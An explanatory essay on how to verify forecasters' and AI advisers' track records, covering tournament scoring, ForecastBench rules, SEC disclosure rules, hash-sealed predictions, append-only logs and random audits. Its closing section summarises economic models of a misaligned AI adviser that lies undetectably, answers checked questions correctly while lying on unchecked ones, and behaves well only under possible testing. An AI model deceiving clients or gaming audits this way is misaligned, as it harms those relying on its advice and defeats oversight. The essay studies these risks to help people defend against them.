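Suppose a forecaster expects to score +10 per question, with a standard deviation of 30. On ten independent questions, the square of the expected total is 10,000 and the variance is 9,000. Almost half the expected square of the total therefore comes from luck, and exaggerating forecasts to make the total more variable might raise the expected square. On 300 questions, luck contributes only 3%. This fits Metaculus's claim that the method is "essentially proper" in a tournament with enough independent questions.

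Metaculus has considered other ways to stop good forecasters from avoiding questions. One would let users choose, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question counts towards their average, and they couldn't change their choice later. Metaculus recognises that users could still choose strategically, but it would at least get their forecasts on the questions they excluded, and readers could see which questions those were.

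### ForecastBench and the 95% requirement

AI systems don't get tired or lose interest, so an organiser can reasonably require them to answer nearly every question. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the procedure for outside developers. Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute publishes 500 questions at midnight, and developers have until the end of that day to submit forecasts. The institute publishes each set of forecasts a day later and waits 50 days before ranking the system. Developers therefore can't wait for helpful news or withdraw forecasts after seeing how they are doing.

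According to Dominus, a system has to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the institute fills in a forecast of 50% for any it misses. If the institute ignored missing answers instead, a system could still improve its score by skipping hard questions. For example, a system with an average Brier score of 0.10 could improve it to about 0.092 if it could identify and skip the 5% of questions on which it expected to score 0.25. That gain of 0.008 is larger than the 0.0047 by which Cassi AI's system led the superforecasters on market questions. With 50% filled in, the system gains nothing by skipping those questions, because a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

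Under the original rule, Karger and colleagues filled in 50% for unanswered questions based on data series, but for those from prediction markets and forecasting sites they filled in the crowd's forecast on the day answers were due. A system could therefore have matched the crowd on half the benchmark by leaving those questions unanswered. Very few systems can do better by answering, since most of those that Dominus tested did worse than the market. Karger and colleagues reported that the top models answered every question, so the rule didn't affect them.

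Filling in 50% for missing answers can heavily penalize a system that misses questions by accident. On a question with a market price of 95% or higher, a forecaster who copies the price has an expected score of at most 0.0475 if the price is the true probability, while a missing answer scores 0.25. A software fault that loses 5% of a system's answers, all on questions like this, would worsen its average by at least 0.01, about twice Cassi's lead. A developer may deserve some penalty for unreliable software, but a reader would want to know that the cause wasn't bad forecasting.

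### Limits on entries

Fixing the questions doesn't prevent anyone from entering many times and showing only the best result, so organisers also have to limit entries. Metaculus's competition rules allow each person one entry, whatever e-mail addresses or devices they use, and a second entry voids all of that person's entries. People can't share an account or enter as a team unless a particular competition allows it.

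*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how a forecaster can also raise her relative score by creating puppet accounts that make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. Suppose she and 20 others all forecast 90%, which is the true probability, so everyone's peer score is zero. If she adds five puppets that forecast 10%, her expected peer score rises to +35, almost twice the winning bot's average score in Metaculus's spring tournament.

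The other 20 forecasters gain the same +35, so she gets ahead only of people who skipped the question. The trick would work best on obscure questions that few people answer. It would fail on GJ Open in this example, because that site compares forecasters with the median, which stays at 90% until about half the accounts are puppets.

Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user, though a company can still enter more than one bot, as Preseen did. No human may intervene in a bot's forecasts, and the bot must post its reasoning with each one. Developers must be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot works, and to let Metaculus inspect the code.

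These rules can't stop five colleagues from each registering a copy of the same bot. If the copies' luck were correlated at 0.75, the best of the five would finish about 320 points above their average over the spring tournament's 297 questions, which is more than twice the actual winner's 149-point lead over second place. Inspecting the code might reveal the copying, but small changes to each bot would make it hard to prove.

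Metaculus also can't see how many versions a developer tried on old questions before entering one. This matters much less, because a version that got lucky on the old questions is no more likely to get lucky on the tournament's new ones.

Separating humans from AIs is harder still. Bots usually can't win prizes in the human competitions, but people may use AI tools as long as the forecasts they submit reflect their own decisions. Nobody outside can reliably check whether they do. If 100 people follow the advice of one AI system with small changes, the ranking will show 100 human entrants, and that system will have had 100 chances to produce a winner.

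### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs contests that compare bots with professional forecasters on a shared set of questions. The top ten bots came close to the professionals in both 2026 contests, trailing by 1.25 points per question in spring and 0.26 in summer. In the spring contest, the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, and Metaculus compared both sides on the same 99 questions, so neither side could have gained by answering easier ones.

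A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had found that the bots trailed by 20 points on 93 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.4 to 28.6. The spring interval ran from 4.9 points behind to 2.4 ahead. The intervals are far apart, so the bots almost certainly closed much of the gap, but it is unclear whether they have drawn level. With results as variable as those in the spring, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions to measure the gap to within one point either way.

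The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won, so the difference in average score was too small to rule out chance. The average score is a better guide to accuracy than the share of questions won, because it accounts for how wrong each side was.

The treatment of missing answers affects individual rankings even when the questions are fixed in advance. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot on total score. Each professional had answered at least 96 of the 99 questions. Preseen's second bot, Chestnut, had answered only 71 and came 15th. Its average of 23.2 points would have put it fifth in a ranking by average score, ahead of six of the professionals.

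Chestnut may have been as good as its average suggests, but that average has a 95% interval from 11 to 35, and nobody can tell from it how Chestnut would have done on the other 28 questions. In the full bot tournament, FutureSearch's bot had an average good enough for the top five but came 41st because it answered only 51 of 297 questions. Metaculus ranks by total partly to keep bots from winning by luck on a few questions. A client choosing a bot should look at both the total and the average, and ask why any answers are missing.

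The result also depended on the type of question. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on 63 yes/no questions and by 5.0 on nine multiple-choice ones, but led by 3.5 on 21 questions that asked for a number. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups. But if the differences were real, a set split evenly between yes/no and numerical questions would have put the bots ahead by about half a point.

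### What a fixed set leaves open

Whoever writes the questions can influence who wins, even if everyone has to answer them all. ACE's sponsor had good reason to choose useful questions because it wanted the answers. Other organisers may choose questions that are easy to write in bulk or easy to settle. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the questions resolved so far lean towards short-term subjects with plenty of data, where AI systems have an advantage. Any young benchmark will have this problem, because short-term questions resolve first.

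Working conditions can favour one side too. Good Judgment points out that the superforecasters in ForecastBench had to answer many questions in little time and didn't work in teams, where they do best. A one-day deadline suits software much better than people. Identical rules are fair for choosing a system that will work under them, but less fair for measuring what each side could do at its best.

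Forecasters who answer the same questions can also score differently because they have different information. The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own models on identical questions with and without the market price. On the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50, Dominus found a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

Near-certain questions make a test less informative than its length suggests, because competent forecasters will all get nearly the same score on them. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If one adviser's average score is 0.02 better than another's on the uncertain half and they are equal on the rest, the overall gap is only 0.01. The organiser could leave out near-certain questions, but the test would then no longer measure whether an adviser can recognise a near-certainty,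 which overconfident advisers sometimes get badly wrong.

Duplicates have a similar effect. If the scores on n questions have a correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. Ten questions about one election, with a correlation of 0.9, are worth about 1.1. Metaculus gives lower weights to questions that are closely related to others in the same tournament. The organiser should set the weights before anyone knows the outcomes, because otherwise it could change the winner by deciding afterwards which questions were too similar.

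Some questions also drop out after people have answered them. Metaculus doesn't score questions it annuls or finds ambiguous, and it has the final say on every resolution. GJ Open may consult outside experts in a disputed case or declare the question void. Dropping a badly worded question is usually fair, but it can bias the results if one outcome is more likely to cause a dispute. Suppose each event has a 20% chance of happening, and conflicting news reports lead the organiser to annul half the questions where the event seems to have happened but none where it didn't. The event then happens in only 11% of the questions that still count, so an adviser who says 20% will seem to have overestimated.

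Questions that resolve early can distort a ranking. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions. Each has a 50% chance of resolving as yes in the first week, and otherwise resolves as no at the end. After a week, about five have resolved, all as yes, so a forecaster who predicted 99% on every question looks almost perfect. After five years the rest resolve as no, and the forecaster's Brier score goes from 0.0001 to about 0.49. Metaculus therefore assigns nearly every question to a ranking period before forecasting begins, and keeps it there even if it closes early. The forecaster's early successes then count only in the five-year ranking, together with the failures.

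## Keeping a complete record outside tournaments

Advisers give most of their advice outside tournaments, with no organiser to choose the questions or keep the forecasts. The client usually has to get the record from the adviser, who may have left things out. American investment regulators have dealt with this problem since at least 1961.

### Disclosure rules for investment advisers

That year the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule against advertising practices it thought likely to mislead, as its *Supporting Statement Rule 206(4)-1* explains. An adviser could advertise profitable past recommendations only if it also printed, or offered to send, a list of all its recommendations from at least the past year. According to the SEC's *Advertisements by investment advisers* (2007), the list had to give the date of each recommendation, whether it was to buy, sell or hold,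 the price at the time and the latest price.

A full list exposes an adviser that shows only the ten winners among its twenty tips. The list had to cover at least the most recent year, so the adviser couldn't pick out its best year. But it could choose how much further back to go, and could start the list just after a bad spell. If it offered the list instead of including it, readers who didn't ask for it saw only the winners.

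The SEC later replaced this with the Marketing Rule, which advisers have had to follow since November 2022. The rule doesn't require a full list, but advertisements must present past advice and performance in a "fair and balanced" way. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) gives examples. An adviser can't show only profitable investments as case studies if similar ones lost money. It may list only some of its investments, preferably selecting them the same way every time and by a method unrelated to their results, such as alphabetical order.

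Some of the examples concern selected clients. An adviser might truthfully advertise that more than a hundred clients have stayed with it for over ten years, but the SEC thinks this could mislead if the adviser also loses clients at a very high rate. That would be survivorship bias among clients. An adviser with only two clients also shouldn't advertise that all its clients have made money. The present rule allows testimonials, which the old one banned, but a general warning that results may not be typical doesn't make a misleading selection acceptable. The SEC suggests saying that the testimonial isn't representative and linking to all the testimonials or to a representative sample.

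The Marketing Rule also limits the choice of period. According to the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), an adviser that advertises performance must show the last one, five and ten years with equal prominence, except for private funds. Suppose a fund's yearly results differ from the market's only by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If its adviser could advertise either last year's result or the ten-year average, whichever was better, the fund would appear to beat the market by an average of 3.8 points a year without any skill.

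SEC staff guidance, which has no legal force, relaxed one requirement in March 2025 for extracts, meaning the results of some investments picked out of a portfolio. The staff won't object if an adviser shows an extract's results only before fees, as long as the whole portfolio's results, before and after fees, appear at least as prominently and cover the same period. The adviser can still pick its best investments, but a reader who sees a gain of 40% next to a portfolio that gained 3% can tell how selection affected the result. Guidance added in January 2026 deals with fees and with paid testimonials from people whom an industry body has disciplined. It followed a risk alert in December about the SEC's marketing rule, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC drops new marketing rule guidance for testimonials, net-performance modeling* (2026).

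Proving that an adviser left something out requires the adviser's files, and the SEC plans to revise the rule on which files advisers must keep. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as reducing the burden on advisers, especially for electronic communications. The law firm hopes the change will also clarify what records advisers must keep when they use AI. If they have to keep fewer records, omissions will be harder to trace.

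Unlike the practices above, the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code, deal directly with portfolios that disappear. A firm that follows them groups portfolios with a similar strategy into a composite and reports the average return of them all, weighted by the money in each (CFA Institute, *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms*, 2020). When a portfolio closes, its past returns stay in the composite, up to the last full period in which the firm managed it.

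Suppose a firm runs ten portfolios of £10m each. Over a year, eight gain 10%, and the other two lose 50% and close at year end. The composite permanently shows a 2% loss for that year. Without the closed portfolios, it would show a 10% gain. Keeping them in removes survivorship bias within a strategy, but because portfolios are weighted by size, a firm's small failed experiments hardly affect the result.

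Closed funds can still disappear from other records. According to *Enabling Firms to Present Pooled Fund Specific Performance*, firms must keep a composite on their list for five years after it ends, but can remove a pooled fund as soon as it closes, because nobody can invest in it any more. That makes sense if the list is meant to show what clients can invest in. But a client who uses it to judge the firm will miss the funds that failed, and firms that have gone out of business publish no list.

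These rules depend on regulators or auditors who can inspect an adviser's files. A client who asks an AI adviser about something other than investment will often have no one to do that, so the adviser needs another way to prove what it predicted and when.

### Sealed predictions

An adviser can prove that it made a prediction before the event without revealing the prediction early. It may want to keep a forecast secret because clients pay for it, or because publishing it could affect the outcome. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and even a small change to the text gives a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its string or to find two texts with the same string.

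The adviser writes down the prediction, including the date and source that will settle it, adds a long random number, and publishes the hash of the whole text. After the event, it reveals the text and the number so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Without the random number, readers could hash guesses such as "The bill will pass" and "The bill will fail" and see which one matched. Somebody other than the adviser also has to vouch for when the hash was published, since the adviser could backdate a hash on its own website.

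A matching hash proves that the adviser had written the text by that date, but it doesn't prove that the adviser hadn't also written the opposite. With ten yes/no questions, an adviser can seal a "yes" and a "no" for each, publish 20 hashes, and later open the ten correct ones. If clients insist that all ten answers go into one document, the adviser needs 1,024 documents to cover every combination, which a computer can produce almost instantly. The adviser can spread the hashes over many accounts to hide how many there are. Someone who sees only the opened document, like someone who sees only the winning letters from the stock-tip scam, can't tell how many wrong predictions were made.

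Clients can require the adviser to open every sealed forecast by a fixed date, but they also have to decide how to score any that stay sealed. Treating them as forecasts of 50%, as ForecastBench does with missing answers, would be a mistake. An adviser could seal both 0% and 100% on every question, then open only the correct one. It would get a Brier score of 0 for that forecast and 0.25 for the other, an average of 0.125. That is about as good as the general public's score on ForecastBench in 2024, and it requires no knowledge of the questions. If unopened forecasts get the worst possible score, 1, the average is 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 the adviser would have got by sealing a single forecast of 50%. Scoring missing answers as 50% is safe in a tournament only because forecasters have to decide whether to answer before the outcome is known.

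A weak hash function allows the same trick with a single seal. In November 2007, the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the 2008 American presidential election, and published a hash as proof. They had made the hash with MD5, an older hash function, and had prepared twelve PDF files with that same hash, each naming a different winner. They did it to show that nobody should rely on MD5 for this purpose.

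The trick works because a PDF can contain data that doesn't appear on the page. The cryptographers could calculate extra data that brought MD5 to the same internal state for two files, which then had the same hash as long as their endings were identical. They could match more files in the same way, with eleven such steps for twelve files. Counting the seals wouldn't have exposed the trick, because there was only one. A stronger function such as SHA-256 prevents this, since nobody has published two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Short plain text is also safer than a PDF, because any extra data would be visible.

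### Deleted predictions and append-only logs

Many people post predictions in public instead of sealing them, but the record may be incomplete if they can delete posts. On 13 July 2014, Germany beat Argentina 1–0 in the World Cup final with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. A Twitter account had posted these details in separate messages before the match, as supposed proof that the result was fixed. The usual explanation is that it had posted many other possibilities and deleted the wrong ones afterward.

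Deleting wrong predictions makes it very easy to fake a track record. Someone can cover ten possible scores, twenty possible scorers and four periods of play in 34 separate posts. Once the wrong ones are deleted, the three that remain look like one correct choice out of 800 combinations. In the mailing scam, a sender would need 800 recipients to be sure of sending someone the correct combination.

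To prevent this, an adviser has to use an append-only log, which lets it add entries but not remove them. One way to build such a log is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Changing or deleting an old forecast then changes every hash that follows. The adviser could still rebuild the whole chain, so outsiders need to keep copies of the latest hash. They also need to compare their copies, or the adviser could show different logs to different clients.

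The log should number its entries publicly, so that a client who is shown numbers 3, 8 and 15 knows to ask about the other twelve. It should also record each question when it arrives, before the adviser answers. Otherwise the adviser could decline hard questions without leaving a record. Private advice can stay private, because the log can hold hashes and the adviser can show each client the text of their own entries.

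Even a complete log can mislead if the developer keeps more than one, since it could run 1,000 instances that only guess, give each its own log, and advertise the best. A developer therefore has to keep a single log covering every instance it runs, including withdrawn versions, and should label each forecast with the version that made it. This requirement is the hardest to enforce, because hashes don't show whether two companies have the same owner.

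Clients can help check that the record is complete. If the adviser signs a receipt for each forecast, a client whose receipt doesn't match any entry has proof of an omission. Suppose an adviser leaves out the worst 5% of its forecasts, and 50 clients each check one receipt chosen at random from all the receipts. The chance that at least one client finds a forecast missing is 92%. To hide its mistakes, the adviser would have to leave forecasts out before it knew which were wrong, or remove them later and break the chain.

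### Random audits

A client can estimate how often an adviser's advice is wrong without seeing its whole record. They can list the advice they have used, draw a random sample and have somebody check it thoroughly. Because the client makes the list and draws the sample, the adviser can't choose the questions. If the client draws the sample after the adviser has answered, the adviser also can't take extra care over the answers in it.

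Suppose the client draws 50 pieces of advice and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this is about (1 − e)⁵⁰. For n draws, the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 ÷ n. For 50 draws it is 5.8%, so the client can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 6%.

| Random draws without an error | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
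|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One error in the 50 draws would raise the limit to 9.1%, and two would raise it to about 12%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this adviser's error rate is below 6%. That chance also depends on what the client believed about advisers beforehand.

The limit holds even if the adviser's mistakes are closely related, because the randomness comes from the client's draw. But it applies only to the list the client drew from. If that list contains tax advice from January to June, a clean sample gives no such guarantee for medical advice, or for tax advice in July after the developer has updated the system. The list also leaves out advice that the client rejected, so the audit measures how many errors get through, which is what matters for avoiding harm. If the client is good at spotting nonsense,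 the adviser itself will be wrong more often than that.

A small audit can easily miss rare disasters. If an adviser makes a ruinous mistake once in every 200 answers, a random sample of 50 answers has a 78% chance of containing no such mistake. A client who knows which decisions are dangerous can check those separately. If 20 out of 1,000 pieces of advice concern something that could bankrupt the client, a random sample of 50 has about a 35% chance of including none of them. The client would do better to check all 20 and draw the rest of the sample from the other 980.

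Answers that nobody can check cause more trouble. If ten of the 50 draws can't be checked, replacing them with ten others would limit the audit to checkable advice. The 40 clean results put an upper limit of about 7% on the error rate for that advice. If the client counts all ten uncheckable answers as mistakes, the limit for the whole list is about 32%. More draws would bring that limit closer to 20%, but not below it as long as a fifth of the advice can't be checked.

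### Advice that resolves late or never

Some advice can never be checked because the client follows it. Suppose an AI adviser assesses 100 people who want a loan, and the bank lends only to the 60 it recommends. The bank learns how many of the 60 repay, but not whether the other 40 would have. An adviser that wrongly turns down dozens of reliable borrowers can therefore have a perfect record. The bank could find out by lending to a few of the rejected applicants, chosen at random, if it can afford to lose the money. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice to have an operation has no similar way to find out what would have happened without it.

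Some advice can't be checked for decades, so clients have to judge it by the adviser's results on other questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, discusses how well AI forecasters' skill might carry over from one kind of question to another, and describes four kinds on which they may do worse than on ordinary ones.

In an earlier test, AI systems had done worse on conditional questions, such as what happens if a certain party wins. The blog's author asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute whether this problem would disappear all at once when systems became clever enough, and they said they expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were ahead of the average smart person.

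Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not tell the client what to do. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad this year. If it is bad, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning the next election, and the economy has a 70% chance of being bad afterwards. If it is good, those chances are 40% and 20%. Suppose also that the election result has no effect on the economy. The chance of a bad economy after the election is still 53% if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses, because a bad economy helps the opposition win and tends to last. A forecaster who gives those two figures is perfectly calibrated, but a voter would be wrong to treat them as a reason to vote against the opposition.

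The voter needs a causal forecast, which compares the two results with everything else held equal. An AI system could approximate this by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask of a human but only adds to the cost of running an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Such studies are hard to do because we can't observe what would have happened under other circumstances.

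The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can change one decision in a saved game, replay it many times and see what difference the change makes. The essay's author thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and in reality, even if reality is harder to forecast overall. This is only a hope so far. A game has fixed rules, and an AI that has learned them may find causes much easier to trace than it would in politics.

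Progress in AI is another subject on which a good general record may be a poor guide. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year, which the essay counts among their failures. Some experts aren't worried, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and because different AI abilities advance together, so years of errors might amount to one big error. Others suspect that the forecasters' usual method, starting from how often something has happened in the past and adjusting slightly, doesn't suit this field. A client can't tell which group is right by looking at the forecasters' results on elections and interest rates. According to the experts, telling the AI to assume fast progress doesn't help, because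 the AI just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow.

Almost no track record exists for long-range forecasts. The essay cites one encouraging study of forecasts over twenty-five years, but humans made those forecasts. An ideal test would remove all information about modern events from an AI and then have it forecast them. Until someone manages that, confidence in an AI's forecast for 2050 has to rest mainly on the assumption that its skill at forecasting a few months ahead extends to decades.

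### Advisers that may be misaligned

An adviser might be less honest, as well as less able, on questions that nobody can check. In two recent economic models, a client must decide how far to rely on an adviser that may be misaligned, meaning that it may not be trying to help. Both models assume the worst such an adviser could do, which is cautious because a misaligned AI might merely be careless about the client's interests.

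*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a risky treatment that helps 40 patients in every 100. A hospital gains 1 point for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats needlessly. The hospital lets an AI see a trait that 40 of the 100 patients have, and asks how the trait relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the 40 with the trait are exactly those who need treatment. An honest AI reports this, and the hospital gains 40 points by treating them.

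A misaligned AI that knows the same fact can instead report that nobody with the trait needs treatment, and that two-thirds of the other 60 patients do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, which matches the hospital's own data, so checking the AI against everything already known wouldn't expose the lie. The hospital treats all 60, none of whom need it, and loses 60 points.

The hospital can limit the damage by showing the AI less. If it reveals only a trait that picks out just under 20 of the 100 patients, the AI can't get it to treat the larger group. To justify that, the AI would have to claim that at least half of those 80 or so patients need treatment, which is more than the 40 the hospital knows about. The results per 100 patients are:

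| Trait shown to the AI | Best case, honest AI | Worst case, misaligned AI | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that 40 patients have | +40 | −60 | Below 1/3 |
| One that just under 20 have | +20 | −20 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need the treatment, the middle option is never the best choice. The hospital should show the AI enough to sort all the patients if the chance of misalignment is below a half, and nothing if it is above. These results assume that the hospital's old data are correct, that it can find traits as common or as rare as it likes, and that it knows nothing about how those traits relate to the illness. If the hospital had some medical knowledge, it could rule out more of the lies.

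*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a client who has received an adviser's report and must decide how seriously to take it. The adviser tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. The client wants the best result they can guarantee whatever a misaligned adviser does. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the client should take reports within a certain range, called the trust region, at face value and treat a more extreme report as if it lay at the edge of that range.

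Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, the adviser knows which, and there is a 90% chance that the adviser is honest. A misaligned adviser does most harm by always lying, so the report is right 90% of the time. When the adviser claims to be certain, the client should act as if it had said 90%, and can then combine that with their own evidence in the normal way. If the adviser says the statement is true and the client's own evidence favors false by four to one, the odds that it is true are 9 × 1 to 1 × 4, or 9 to 4, which is a probability of 69%. If the client had taken the adviser's certainty literally, their own evidence could not have changed the probability.

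Dworczak and Smolin show that for any true-or-false question, the client can't guarantee any benefit from the advice unless the adviser is more likely than not to be honest. If the probability of honesty is 50%, a misaligned adviser can make the report worthless by always lying. If the probability is lower, a misaligned adviser can do the same by lying only some of the time.

An adviser can be useful at much lower levels of trust when there are more possible answers. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and the adviser knows who did it. If it is honest with probability 20%, it will name the culprit at least 20% of the time, whatever it does otherwise, compared with 10% for a guess. The adviser is therefore useful here if its probability of honesty is above 10%. In general, this threshold lies between one divided by the number of possible answers and a half, depending on what the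 adviser could know. The result assumes that any extra information would help the client decide.

Both models require a probability that the adviser is honest, but neither includes a way to estimate it. A good track record raises that probability only if a misaligned adviser would have been less likely to produce it than an honest one. An adviser that can tell which answers people will check could get all of those right and lie about the rest. Its record would then be as good as an honest adviser's, so the client would learn about its ability but not its honesty.

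Random audits help here if the adviser can't predict which answers somebody will check. In a 2024 model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, which Fudenberg and Liang summarise, a client gives an AI test tasks that look the same as real ones. If there are enough tests and the AI can't properly remember earlier tasks, the client does as well as if they had known from the start whether it was aligned, because a misaligned AI either gives itself away or behaves well to avoid being caught. Making the tests convincing is difficult. Nobody can set a realistic test on the climate in 2100 and mark it next week, so an AI asked about 2100 can be fairly sure that nobody will check its answer soon.
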